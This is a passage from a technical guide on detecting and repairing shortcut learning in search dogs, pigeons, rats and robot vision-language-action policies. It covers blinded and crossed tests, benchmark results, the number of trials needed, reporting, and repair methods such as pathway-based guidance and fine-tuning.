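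Lit and colleagues (2011) examined a similar problem in police dogs by telling handlers that a marker showed where a target odor was hidden, although there was no target. DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, report that false alerts were more common when handlers believed a target was present. The handlers called the alerts, and nobody analyzed the dogs' behavior directly. The handlers may have cued their dogs or called alerts that the dogs had not given.

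DeChant and colleagues tested a weaker kind of knowledge. Twenty professional and 39 sport teams searched three rooms, with one target in each of the first two and none in the third. Half the handlers knew there were two targets and one empty room, and the rest knew only that there were three rooms.

In the empty room, 8 of the 20 professional handlers and 20 of the 39 sport handlers called a false alert. Knowing the number of targets made no measurable difference to this rate. But among sport teams, uninformed handlers searched the empty room 69 seconds longer than informed ones, and their dogs looked back at them about three times as often. Eight informed sport handlers had already found both targets and should have known that the last room was empty, but two of them still called an alert there.

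This result is compatible with that of Lit and colleagues. Being told the number of targets is much less suggestive than seeing a marker at a supposed hiding place. Many informed handlers had also missed a target earlier, so they could reasonably expect to find one in the third room. In a survey afterward, the two groups reported similar expectations about that room, so the information may not have changed their beliefs much.

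In a *single-blind* test of a dog team, the handler does not know where the target is, but someone else present does. That person can give away the location by stopping, staring or holding their breath as the dog gets close. In a *double-blind* test, nobody who could influence the search knows the location.

DeChant and colleagues compared single-blind and double-blind searches with 14 professional and 39 sport teams and found no significant difference in accuracy. The same researcher judged both searches and knew the target's location each time, but she watched the single-blind search and faced a wall during the double-blind one. She was also trained to avoid giving unintentional cues, which even Pfungst found difficult. Each team made only one search of each kind, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. It shows that a careful observer doesn't necessarily spoil a test,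 but an instructor who badly wants the dog to pass may be less careful, so it is safer to keep anyone who knows the location out of the room.

A double-blind test still leaves several cues in place. The person who hid the target may have left a scent trail, and the target's container may differ from the others. If every room contains one target, the handler knows there is something to find and may keep searching until the dog alerts. Some rooms should therefore be empty, and the handler should not know how many. Double-blind testing also cannot show whether a dog depends on a particular handler. The women who handled the dogs in the tiger-dropping study did not know where the targets were, yet three dogs found nothing when the stranger handled them.

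A person outside the cameras' view can't cue a robot policy in this way, but people can still bias the test. Someone who hopes the new policy will win may place the cup where it is easier to grasp, or count a hesitant reach as a success. A computer should choose the order of trials and the objects' positions. The person who scores the videos should not know which policy controlled the arm.

### Reading the errors

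Errors can reveal a cue that nobody thought to test. D'Amato and Van Sant (1988) taught monkeys to sort photographs by whether they contained a person. The monkeys' errors suggested that they relied partly on patches of red, which could lead them to mistake a picture without people for one with people. This was not apparent from their success with new photographs, which seemed to show that they had learned to recognize people.

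A pattern like this is only a starting point, because in any dozen mistakes, several will have something in common. The next step is to make new test items that separate the suspected cue from the intended one. For the monkeys, these would be pictures of people with no red in them and pictures of red objects with no people.

In a 2001 study, Ulrike Aust and Ludwig Huber made test pictures of this kind for pigeons. They trained four birds on 80 photographs, half of which showed people. Two birds earned food by pecking at pictures with people, and the other two by pecking at pictures without people. All four learned the task within 12 sessions and could sort new photographs.

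Aust and Huber then placed people from some photographs on backgrounds from others that had contained no people, so the person called for one response and the background for the other. The two birds rewarded for pecking at pictures of people responded to these pictures much as they did to ordinary pictures of people, even when the person was new and the background came from a picture they had learned not to peck at. The other two birds pecked at an intermediate rate, so both the person and the background may have influenced them. With only two birds in each group, it isn't clear whether the reward arrangement caused the difference. In an earlier experiment by Greene (1983), pigeons had mainly followed the background.

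The birds had also learned details of individual pictures. Three of the four could still sort familiar photographs after Aust and Huber cut each one into 256 squares and shuffled the squares, although a square was too small to hold a typical face. Only one bird could sort new photographs shuffled in the same way, but this test used fewer photographs and so was less sensitive. A bird could therefore do well on the training pictures by remembering patches of color, even if it also knew something about people.

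Aust and Huber also tried removing the people from photographs, but they left out the results because traces of the people had probably remained. Traces can also remain when a trainer removes the intended cue from any other test. For example, a tin that once held explosive is not a blank for a dog, even if it looks empty.

With robots, it helps to score the parts of a task separately. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained policies on pairs of objects and skills. In one case, the arm learned to rotate a carrot and to move a banana back five centimeters. In the crossed test, they told it to rotate the banana. The policy earned one point each for handling the right object, using the right skill and completing the task.

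On the trained pairs, π0.5 scored 95.8 percent and OTTER, another VLA, scored 93.8 percent. On the swapped pairs, they scored 38.2 and 30.6 percent. A policy that always chose the right object but did the wrong thing with it would score 33.3 percent. Both policies did roughly this, as the separate scores confirm. They usually went to the banana and moved it back, as in training. The banana should have guided only where they reached, since it was irrelevant to what they should do there.

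Dogs' errors can be just as informative. In the study by DeChant and colleagues, when a team missed a target, the dog had still sniffed the target's hiding place longer than a comparable spot nearby, by about 3 seconds in sport dogs and 9.5 seconds in professional ones. Some of these dogs had probably detected the odor without giving an alert that the handler could recognize, so they may need practice in alerting more than practice with the odor. Among sport dogs, false alerts came about 20 seconds later in the search than correct ones, possibly because a dog that has found nothing for a while tries an alert in the hope of a reward.

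### Four sets of robot tests

Developers can run many of these tests in simulation, where a program can change one feature and keep everything else the same. Four recent sets of tests differ in what they change.

| Test set | What changes |
|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | Camera angle, the arm's starting pose, wording, lighting, background, image noise, or the layout of objects |
| LIBERO-PRO | The objects' appearance, their positions, wording, surroundings, or the task itself |
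| LangGap | Only the instruction, which names a different object, destination or action in the same scene |
| Colosseum V2 | 19 changes, including colors, textures, lighting, camera angle, distractors, object sizes, starting positions and four kinds of altered instruction |

The original LIBERO tests no longer distinguish between good policies. Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *CogACT2* that their model of the same name succeeds in 99.4 percent of them. Their November 2026 results also cover LIBERO-Plus and most of LIBERO-PRO. The table compares CogACT2 with π0.5, in percent.

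| Test | π0.5 | CogACT2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Original LIBERO** | 96.9 | 99.4 |
| **LIBERO-Plus:** camera angle | 78.4 | 91.1 |
| Arm's starting pose | 73.6 | 93.0 |
| Wording | 80.8 | 95.5 |
| Lighting | 96.2 | 99.6 |
| Background | 94.1 | 99.4 |
| Image noise | 89.0 | 95.9 |
| Layout | 84.5 | 90.2 |
| **LIBERO-PRO:** objects' appearance | 85.4 | 87.7 |
| Objects' positions | 28.2 | 32.7 |
| Wording | 95.5 | 98.9 |
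| Task | 25.3 | 33.5 |

CogACT2 handles every change in LIBERO-Plus well, but fails about two thirds of the time when LIBERO-PRO moves the objects or changes the task. It passes 90 percent of the layout tests in LIBERO-Plus, even though these tests also move some objects. One likely reason is that they mix moved targets with added distractors. In 2025, Fei and colleagues found that several policies coped well with distractors but did much worse when the target moved. Developers should check which changes a test category includes before relying on its name.

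*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) kept the scene identical and changed only the robot's task. Its 99 tasks are 40 original LIBERO tasks and 59 new ones. If a scene has k possible tasks, a policy that ignores the instruction can succeed in at most 1/k of them on average. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8 percent of trials on the original tasks and 21.4 percent on the new ones. It succeeded in 29.3 percent of trials when the instruction named a different object, but failed in all 260 trials when the instruction named a different destination, such as the stove instead of the plate.

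Failure on a new task could also mean that the policy lacks the skill. Hou and Zhao showed that π0.5 could learn at least one of the new tasks by training it on 56 demonstrations of that task, which raised its success rate from 3.75 to 90 percent. But that policy had only one task to learn, so it did not need the instruction to choose between tasks.

In Colosseum V2, Morgan and colleagues reworded the instruction, deleted it, replaced it with random words or gave the instruction for another task. A smaller policy called ACT lost almost no success under any of these changes, and the researchers suspect that it ignores language. The two-armed version of π0.5 lost 64 percent of its original success after rewording and 88 percent with another task's instruction. A policy that continues the old task after receiving a new instruction has the fault that a crossed test should detect, so a developer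 who chose the policy with the smaller losses would choose the one with this fault.

Even without any changes, both policies failed in most trials. ACT succeeded in 29.2 percent of one-armed trials and 44.5 percent of two-armed trials, and π0.5 succeeded in 21.2 and 12.6 percent. Visual changes reduced success by an average of about 29 percent for ACT and 8 to 10 percent for π0.5.

Morgan and colleagues also repeated part of the test on a physical arm, using ACT on five tasks with 20 trials per condition. The simulator predicted the actual success rates only moderately well (R² = 0.49, where 1 is perfect). It was better at predicting how much each change would reduce success. When they expressed success as a share of that in the unchanged condition, the simulated and real results differed by 12.3 percentage points on average. Simulation can therefore help a developer decide which cues to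 test first on the real robot.

### Passing one test says little about another

Tsagkas and colleagues tested their own policy, w2VLA, on LIBERO-Plus. It succeeded in 88.6 percent of the original tests and 87.0 percent of those with altered lighting, but only 9.8 percent of those with altered camera angles. In this experiment, the simulator even marked the target's location in the image. The policy had learned which movement went with each location in the image, and that link held only for the original camera angle.

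Other policies have different weaknesses. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2 percent success with altered starting poses, but 60.9 percent with altered camera angles and 58.4 percent with altered layouts. The policy in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) reached 97.9 percent with altered camera angles but 71.0 percent with altered starting poses. A developer can't predict one of these scores from another, so they have to test each cue that will vary in use.

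A total score can hide such a weakness. LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 test variants, of which *DIVA* (2026) counts 1,599 as camera variants. A policy that failed every camera variant and passed all the others would score 84 percent, almost the same as π0.5's actual total of 84.4 percent.

Evaluators also need to compare scores with chance. Liang and colleagues built a test, RoboTwin-Instr, in which the opening image is the same for different instructions. CogACT2 averaged 61.2 percent, the best of the nine models tested. It always pressed or lifted a stapler as instructed, but stacked three blocks in the requested order in only 10.8 percent of trials. There are six possible orders, so a policy that stacked perfectly but ignored the instruction would score about 17 percent. CogACT2's low score may come from poor stacking, poor use of the instruction or both, and an evaluator would have to look at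 the completed stacks to find out.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a learner shows no shortcut in n crossed trials. If its true shortcut rate is s and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − s)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this probability 5 percent:

s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 20 trials, this gives 13.9 percent, so a robot that never took the shortcut in 20 trials could still take it in about one trial in seven. For 60 trials, the limit is 4.9 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answers, 15 and 5 percent. The table also shows the limit when the learner takes the shortcut once.

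| Crossed trials | Upper limit after no shortcuts | Upper limit after one shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The number of trials should depend on how serious an error would be. Twenty may be enough for a robot that sorts cups, since someone can put a misplaced cup back, but twenty is far too few for a dog that searches for bombs. Developers with many candidate models can use the action margin to choose which to test first and spend most of their robot time on those.

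These limits assume that each trial provides new information. If a policy always makes the same movement in the same scene, repeating one layout 60 times is little better than testing it once. In LangGap, π0.5 failed all 260 trials with a changed destination, which would put its true success rate below 1.2 percent if the trials were independent. But the trials covered only 13 tasks, with 20 trials each. Counting each task as one observation gives 0 successes out of 13, which raises the limit for other tasks of the same kind to about 21 percent. Spreading 60 trials over many layouts, rooms and objects is therefore better than repeating one layout.

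An animal can also learn during the test, whereas a robot's policy stays the same unless someone trains it again. If a dog earns a reward for choosing the target odor in every crossed trial, those rewards may weaken the shortcut. If it earns nothing, it may stop responding. The trainer can mix a few crossed trials into ordinary sessions and record the first ones separately, because they best show what the dog had learned beforehand.

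More trials are also needed to detect small losses after a single change. Suppose a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials at its usual table and 14 of 20 at a new one. If the table made no difference, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would still occur by chance about 24 percent of the time. Testing many cues also makes false alarms more likely. With ten harmless changes and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one is about 40 percent. A surprising result should therefore lead to a second test with fresh trials.

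### What to report

A report should let readers judge which explanations the test has ruled out, so it has to describe the training data. The same score can mean different things depending on what the policy was trained on. The policy in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* scored 80.2 percent on LIBERO-Plus after training on the original LIBERO data, and 91.8 percent after training on altered scenes like those in the test. Only the first score measures how the policy copes with such changes without having practiced them.

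The report should also give the exact instructions the policy received, since the fault in the LIBERO-Plus code did not show in the scores. Counts are more useful than percentages alone because readers can calculate the uncertainty from them. *RoboSeed* (2026), for example, reports 1,050 successes in 1,599 camera trials and 942 successes in 1,550 trials with altered starting poses. For dogs, finds and false alerts need separate counts, because a dog that never alerts can look accurate.

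For the robot with the cup and the bowl, the main entries might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Training | 192 demonstrations in 12 settings, with no test scenes among them |
| Policies tested | All three training runs, reported separately; the results below are for the first |
| Training conditions | 57 successes in 60 trials |
| One change | New table, 54 of 60; new lamp, 56 of 60; new camera position, 31 of 60 |
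| Crossed test of instruction and table | 54 trials with the instructed object, 2 with the other object and 4 with neither |
| Shortcut rate | 2 of 60 (3.3%), with an upper limit of about 10% |
| No instruction | Cup in 16 of 30 trials at the wooden table and 14 of 30 at the white one |
| Errors | With the new camera position, the arm usually reached to the left of the correct object |
| Blinding | A computer chose the order, and the scorer did not know which policy was running |
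| Not tested | Other operators, evening light and objects outside the training set |

These results give little evidence that the table controls which object the arm chooses. With the camera in its new position, the arm chose the correct object but misjudged its location, so the developer should look for a dependence on the camera before collecting more demonstrations at different tables.

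## Repairing a learner that already relies on the wrong cue

A crossed test shows which cue controls a learner's behavior, but the repair depends on whether the learner also knows the intended cue. If it never learned that cue, it needs new training. If it did learn it but the wrong cue overrides it, weakening the wrong cue may be enough. With a pigeon, the resistance-to-reinforcement test gives some indication of which case applies. With a robot policy, researchers can block parts of the network and watch what the arm does.

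### Looking at one place and reaching for another

In November 2026 Zhang and colleagues compared six VLAs on five LIBERO tasks in which the arm must pick up a named grocery item and put it in a basket. They recorded where the gripper first closed. In the first test, they swapped the positions of the requested item and another item. Five of the models closed the gripper at the requested item's old position in 796 of 800 trials and never on the item. The sixth, π0.5, closed it on the item in 42 of 200 trials.

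In that test, the old place was both where the arm had always gone in that scene and where the requested item had always stood. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene the same but asked for a different item, which stood in a different place than in its own training task. The arm could now go to its usual place for that scene, to where the newly requested item had stood in training, or to where that item stood now.

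| Model | Trials | Scene's usual target | Requested item's old place | Requested item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

The first three models took a *scene shortcut*, going to the usual place whatever the instruction. The other three mostly took an *instruction shortcut*, going to the location they remembered for the named item. The instruction shortcut is easy to miss, because a developer who changes the instruction and sees π0 move somewhere else could conclude that it understands the request. But π0 would still go to that spot if the item were on the other side of the table.

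Zhang and colleagues then measured attention, the weights that determine how much a network draws on one part of its input while processing another. When an object had moved, π0.5's attention from the object's name to the part of the image showing the object was 6.4 times the image average, compared with 0.8 times in π0. So π0.5 was locating the object even though its arm went to the old place.

Attention doesn't prove that the location had any effect on the movement, so they blocked connections inside the network. In π0.5, the instruction can affect the movement by two routes. On the *grounding pathway*, the image part of the network reads the instruction, and the part that computes the movement reads the result. On the *direct pathway*, the movement part reads the instruction directly. The table shows the results of 200 trials with swapped items.

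| Blocked pathway | Closed on the moved item | Closed at the old place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The first column uses a strict count that never treats trials from two of the five tasks as correct reaches. In those tasks, the moved item stood where another item had stood in training, so the arm might have gone there for the wrong reason. At most 120 of the 200 trials could therefore count, and the rise from 29 to 64 is a rise from 24 to 53 percent of the possible total. The strict count also explains how the policy could complete more tasks than it had correct reaches.

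Blocking the grounding pathway removed every correct reach, so π0.5 was already using the object's location, but the direct pathway was directing the arm to the old place. When all the items were in their usual places, both pathways led to the same spot, so blocking the direct pathway made no practical difference (199 correct reaches in 200 trials). An ordinary test therefore could not have exposed the conflict between the pathways. In π0, neither block produced a single correct reach by the strict count, so the two policies need different repairs even though they failed in nearly the same way.

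Another experiment amounted to a crossed test inside the network. The image part of π0.5 received the real instruction, to pick up the orange juice, while the movement part received an instruction for a different item. In 16 of 50 trials, the arm went to where that other item had stood in training. It never went there when the movement part received the real instruction or none.

### Correcting the movement without retraining

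Zhang and colleagues turned these blocks into a repair. π0.5 begins each movement as random numbers and refines them into a plan in ten steps. At each step the network predicts a velocity, v, which is the next change to the plan. The repair computes v three times: normally, with the object's name hidden from the main camera's part of the network (v₁), and with the direct pathway blocked (v₂). The differences measure what each pathway contributes:

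grounding effect = v − v₁

direct effect = v − v₂.

The new velocity is

v + a × grounding effect − b × direct effect,

with a = 5 and b = 1. Setting b to 1 subtracts the whole of the direct effect.

Suppose positive velocities take the arm toward the moved item and negative ones take it toward the item's old place. The normal velocity is −2, hiding the name makes it −3, and blocking the direct pathway makes it +1. The grounding effect is +1 and the direct effect is −3, so the new velocity is −2 + 5 + 3 = 6, and the arm moves toward the item.

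An earlier method, CAG, compares the normal prediction with one made without an instruction and amplifies the difference. If the velocity without an instruction is 0 in this example, doubling the instruction's effect gives −4, which pushes the arm harder toward the old place. Something similar happened with the alphabet soup: CAG reduced correct reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50.

In the LIBERO-PRO tests with moved grocery items, Zhang and colleagues' method raised π0.5's success rate from 16.6 to 40.8 percent. They had chosen a and b partly on the same tasks, but success still roughly doubled, from 13.9 to 28.2 percent, on trials that shared neither a task nor a starting arrangement with those used to choose a and b. On the original LIBERO tasks, their method lowered success only from 96.7 to 95.2 percent, while CAG lowered it to 87.7 percent. The two methods did about equally well on another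 set of tests that changed the instruction.

The method can only strengthen what the policy has already learned. It raised correct reaches for the milk from none to 46 out of 50, but in the same tests the policy never reached the barbecue sauce, and the sauce's name did not draw π0.5's attention to it. When applied to π0, the method produced correct reaches in 1.2 percent of trials and no successes.

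Distance is another limit. When items from a different group of tasks moved more than 30 centimeters, the arm reached half of them but completed only 13 percent of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the policy's estimate of the direction with the true direction. The arm reached 81 percent of the items, but success rose only to 18 percent, so most of the remaining failures came after the reach. All these tests used one simulated arm. The extra computation also lengthens each decision from about 0.16 to 0.25 seconds.

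A developer who has no access to the inside of a policy can use a related method from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*. A person or a detection program marks the target object in the first image, and other programs track it and paint it out of every later image. The policy then predicts the action twice, with and without the object in view. If p is an action's probability with the object and q its probability without it, the robot chooses with probability proportional to

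p × (p/q)^α,

where α sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose a policy gives the old place a probability of 0.6 and the object's current place 0.4. With the object painted out, these become 0.8 and 0.2. For α = 1, the new scores are 0.6²/0.8 = 0.45 and 0.4²/0.2 = 0.8, or 36 and 64 percent after rescaling, so the robot now favors the right place. But if painting out the object changes nothing, p/q is 1 for every action and the policy stays the same, so this method, too, depends on the right cue already having some influence.

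On nine simulated tasks, average success rose from 17 to 24 percent for OpenVLA, from 16 to 21 percent for a policy called Octo, and from 65 to 70 percent for π0. However, π0's success at putting an eggplant in a basket fell from 93 to about 87 percent. Wu and colleagues report that π0's performance more than doubled on a physical robot. The method needs a program that can find the object, and a developer who has one might also consider giving the policy the object's location directly.

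### Repair with new examples

If the learner lacks the knowledge it needs, someone has to supply it, but a person watching a robot fail often can't tell which feature caused the failure. Andi Peng and colleagues proposed a solution in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023). After a failure, their system looks for a change to the scene that would have let the robot succeed, and shows it to the user. Suppose a robot fails to fetch a blue mug but would have fetched a red one. The user says that the color doesn't matter. The system then generates copies of the demonstrations with mugs of many colors and trains the policy further on them.

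The main attraction of this approach is that the user doesn't have to suspect the color in advance. It suits cues that can change while the right movement stays the same. An instruction shortcut is harder to repair. π0 would succeed if the soup were put back in its old place. The user can say that the place is irrelevant, but new examples with the soup elsewhere need new movements as well as new images. Among the later methods that Zhang and colleagues cite, *CAST* (2026) adds counterfactual labels, which describe what could have happened instead, to improve how VLAs follow instructions.

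Zhang and colleagues also tested RSS, a version of π0.5 that another group had trained further. With the salad dressing 25 centimeters from its usual place, their own method never reached it, but RSS reached it in 98 percent of trials and completed the task in half. Neither method reached the ketchup, which had been moved 38 centimeters. Across all the moved grocery items, RSS succeeded in 54.8 percent of trials. RSS also uses a form of guidance while it runs, so the further training may not explain all of its success.

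A developer who can record new demonstrations can repair the learner with the same additions that help in first training, either the missing combinations or a third object shared between settings, as in the experiment with two camera angles. Animal researchers have spent much longer than robotics researchers studying how well such repairs last.

### The old response comes back

Trainers often try to remove an unwanted response by no longer rewarding it. The response declines (*extinction*), but a change of context can bring it back (*renewal*). Khoo, Sciascia and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding*, measured renewal in rats. Each rat learned that one ten-second sound came with a drink of alcohol or sugar water, while another sound did not. After 19 daily sessions, the rats were putting their heads into the drinking port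 when they heard the first sound. They then had 12 sessions in which that sound came without a drink.

One group of 23 rats learned the response in chamber A and underwent extinction in chamber B, which had a different floor, walls and smell. After the response had declined, the rats heard the sound in both chambers, still without a drink. Nineteen of the 23 responded more in A, by an average of about 12 port entries per test (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 18). The rats had received no reward in the meantime, so the extinction sessions had suppressed the response in B without erasing it.

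Even the details of old behavior can return. In *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, rats had a row of levers, and in one experiment only the middle one earned a reward. During extinction, the rats spread their presses more widely. When they returned to the original context, both the pressing and its old pattern briefly reappeared.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule gives one explanation for why an extinguished response can return when the animal leaves the room where extinction took place. Suppose the cue starts extinction with a strength of 1, the room is new and has a strength of 0, and both have the same learning rate. Without reward, the cue and the room lose equal amounts of strength on each trial until their sum is zero. The cue ends at 0.5 and the room at −0.5, which means that the room predicts the absence of reward. The animal stops responding in that room, but the cue keeps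 half its original strength, so the animal responds to it again elsewhere.

If the trainer then repeats extinction in a second new room, the cue's strength falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and in a third room to 0.125. This agrees with a fear experiment that Paskewitz and colleagues describe, in which extinction in three contexts left less fear in a new context than extinction in one. They also describe rats that later showed less renewal after receiving extra shocks, not paired with the cue, during extinction. Under the rule, the extra shocks keep the room from becoming a signal of safety, so the cue has to lose more strength.

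A new place is less likely to bring the response back than the original one. Khoo and colleagues trained another 23 rats in A, extinguished the response in B and tested them in a third chamber, C. Fifteen responded more in C than they had at the end of extinction, but the average rise was only about 3.5 entries and was not statistically significant. A last group of 23 had both training and extinction in A and was tested in B, where only 6 responded more.

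This suggests repairing a fault in the place where the animal learned it, although the response may decline more slowly there at first, as it did in these rats. The evidence for doing so is mixed. In Khoo and colleagues' table of earlier experiments, the response came back in all 15 studies that returned animals to the training context. It also came back in 5 of the 11 studies that used one place for training and extinction and another for the test. It would be safer to work in the original place and in several others.

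In the same way, good behavior can survive while bad behavior overrides it. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments with rats that pressed a lever for food pellets during a tone. The experimenters later made the pellets repellent by pairing them with illness. Rats that had earned a pellet during every tone kept pressing out of habit, while rats that had earned one during only half the tones pressed less, because their pressing still depended on the pellet's value. An unexpected reward or a new context could restore goal-directed behavior, so habit had not destroyed the ability to act for a goal. π0.5 resembles this case more than it resembles extinction, because it still has the sound knowledge that the shortcut overrides.

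### Small cues can be the context

To vary the context during a repair, a trainer has to know what the animal treats as the context. Peschken, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*, tested seven pigeons in a cross-shaped arena 3.5 meters across. Each arm had its own colored lighting and a large shape on a monitor at the end. The birds chose between two pictures on a small touchscreen, and in training one picture earned food. Extinction took place in a different arm, with a new background color on the touchscreen. For the final test, the researchers restored either the original arm or the original screen color, but not both.

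Restoring the arm, which made up the bird's whole surroundings, brought back an average of 7.0 responses, while restoring the color of the small screen brought back 14.2.

In a second experiment, the color appeared only with the dot that started each trial and disappeared before the bird chose. The color was visible for three or four seconds less than before, and restoring it no longer brought the response back. Peschken and colleagues conclude that a cue becomes the context through the ordinary rules of learning, and that being present during choice and feedback helps. All the birds did the second experiment after the first, and renewal had been weakening with repetition, so practice may account for part of the drop in renewal.

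If the same holds for dogs, a trainer who corrects a dog's fault in five buildings but always uses the same tins and treat pouch may have changed the context less than it seems. The trainer should also vary whatever the dog perceives while deciding whether to alert.

### When targets are rare

In search dogs, extinction can itself be the problem that needs repair. The explosives dogs stopped searching the empty path properly, and later retraining there failed. Waggoner (2021) describes the difference between work and training settings as a general problem for detector dogs. Trainers can plant real explosives at the workplace to keep dogs interested, but this is often dangerous or impractical.

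In *Performance decline by search dogs in repetitive tasks, and mitigation strategies* (2015), Porritt, Shapiro and colleagues tested a harmless odor as a substitute for explosives. They trained 21 dogs to find three explosives and the harmless odor, then moved them to a work site for six weeks. One group found no targets there, another was rewarded for finding the harmless odor, and a third was rewarded for finding the three explosives. All the dogs also had two refresher days elsewhere, with rewards for all four odors.

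Despite the refresher days, the group without targets searched much less at the work site and detected fewer of the targets hidden there at the end. The other two groups kept up their detection of all four odors. Even the dogs rewarded only for the harmless odor still found the explosives. A security team could therefore occasionally hide a harmless target at an airport, if it has first trained the dogs on that odor and varies the target's containers and hiding places.

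In *A laboratory model of canine search vigilance decrement, I* (2023), Aviles-Rosa, DeChant and colleagues at Texas Tech University reproduced the decline in two similar rooms, using a machine that presented odors at three ports. They cut the share of trials with a target from 90 to 10 percent in the room that represented the workplace. All the dogs got worse there but still did well in the training room. Most of the decline came from poor searching. Dogs that were doing badly also differed in how they held their tails, how long they took to start and how much time they spent on their surroundings, so a handler could notice the problem before the dog misses a target. When the share of target trials returned to 90 percent, all the dogs recovered.

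This recovery contrasts with the failure on the empty path. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the number of finds is an obvious possible explanation. With targets in 90 percent of trials, a session of 40 trials contains 36 targets, whereas the dogs on the path had one a day.

The same laboratory then tried to prevent the decline. In *Increasing odor detection performance after training with progressively leaner schedules* (2023), DeChant, Aviles-Rosa and colleagues first trained eighteen dogs in the training room. They kept nine on 90 percent target trials. For the other nine, they lowered the share ten points at a time to 20 percent, making each reduction only after the dog had scored at least 85 percent in two sessions. Both groups then worked in the other room with targets on 10 percent of trials.

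| Measure in the work room | Constant 90% | Gradual reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 60% | 91% |
| Targets found | 71% | 98% |
| Trials without a complete search or response | 35% | 7% |

Dogs in both groups almost never missed the target once they put their noses into its port. They still knew the odor, but their searching had declined. More practice with the odor alone would not have addressed that problem.

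The figures for gradual reduction exclude one dog, Pumpkin, who stopped performing in both rooms. Gradual reduction therefore seems to have caused the problem it was meant to prevent in one dog out of nine. Three dogs in the other group kept performing well without it, perhaps because earlier experiments had given them practice with rare targets.

Gradual reduction probably works because empty trials stop being informative. If a dog is used to finding targets on 90 percent of trials, the probability of three empty trials in a row is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, so they are strong evidence that something has changed. If it is used to finding them on 20 percent, the probability is 0.8³, or 51 percent, so three empty trials are very weak evidence of a change. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, rewards that did not depend on searching failed to keep the dogs searching.

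DeChant and colleagues also worked with 23 certified explosives dogs. At first, with targets on 10 percent of trials, the dogs and their handlers were right 67 percent of the time. During three days of training, one group of dogs had gradually rarer targets, while the other still had targets on 90 percent of trials. In later tests with targets on 10, 5 or 0 percent of trials, the first group scored 93 percent and the second scored 82 percent. The second group's improvement presumably came from practice with the equipment, so the schedule itself accounts for about 11 points.

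Texas Tech University's *Learning and Tools* page recommends introducing empty areas into training gradually. Few handlers seem to train much with empty areas. In an earlier survey of 38 professional handlers, 75 percent ran at most one empty search per training session, and 13 percent never ran any.

### Does fine-tuning erase a shortcut?

Fine-tuning a faulty robot policy, which means training it further on better data, may suppress the shortcut without removing it. The jacket example, in which the object had a strength of 0.25 and the jacket 0.75, shows how the shortcut could survive. Suppose the trainer stops wearing the jacket and rewards the dog for going to the object. The object's strength rises to 1, but the jacket's stays at 0.75 because the jacket is absent from every trial. The dog passes every test without the jacket, but its old response can return when the trainer wears the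 jacket again.

The same arithmetic applies to a linear model trained by gradient descent, since the weight of an input that is zero throughout the new data never changes. A deep network is less predictable because its features share weights, so changing them for one image can alter the response to another. The calculation therefore shows only that a shortcut can survive fine-tuning.

Some findings suggest that training can leave earlier learning in place. After task scrubbing, for example, the policy's image features still contained the information that the shortcut used. Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5 could match names to moved objects before it was trained on LIBERO, and that it kept this ability while learning to go to remembered places. A shortcut may likewise survive training meant to repair it.

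The repair data should therefore include the old cue. If a robot arm learned to take the cup at the wooden table, new demonstrations at ten other tables may not weaken that link. The developer should return to the wooden table and record demonstrations of taking each of the other objects there. The crossed test after the repair should also use that table, with the original camera and lighting, because renewal is most likely under those conditions.

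A second check, similar to the pigeon tests, is to train the repaired policy briefly on data in which the old cue again predicts the task, and to give the same training to a policy that never had the shortcut. If the repaired policy picks up the shortcut much faster, some of the shortcut survived the repair. This check matters most for a robot that will keep learning from new recordings, since those may contain the old pairing.

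Starting again is better when the old cue will be common in use, mistakes are costly and the repaired policy still fails crossed tests in the original setting. It also makes sense when the developer has found several shortcuts and can rebalance the whole dataset, because repairing one shortcut may strengthen another. Starting again rarely requires going back to random weights, because the developer, unlike an animal trainer, can return to the pretrained model as it was before the faulty training.

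The developer should first check that the pretrained model has the necessary abilities. Zhang and colleagues found that π0 attended only weakly to named objects even before it was trained on LIBERO, although the image-and-text model it was built from could find them. Returning to the pretrained version of π0 would therefore recover little, and a different pretrained model would probably be a better starting point.
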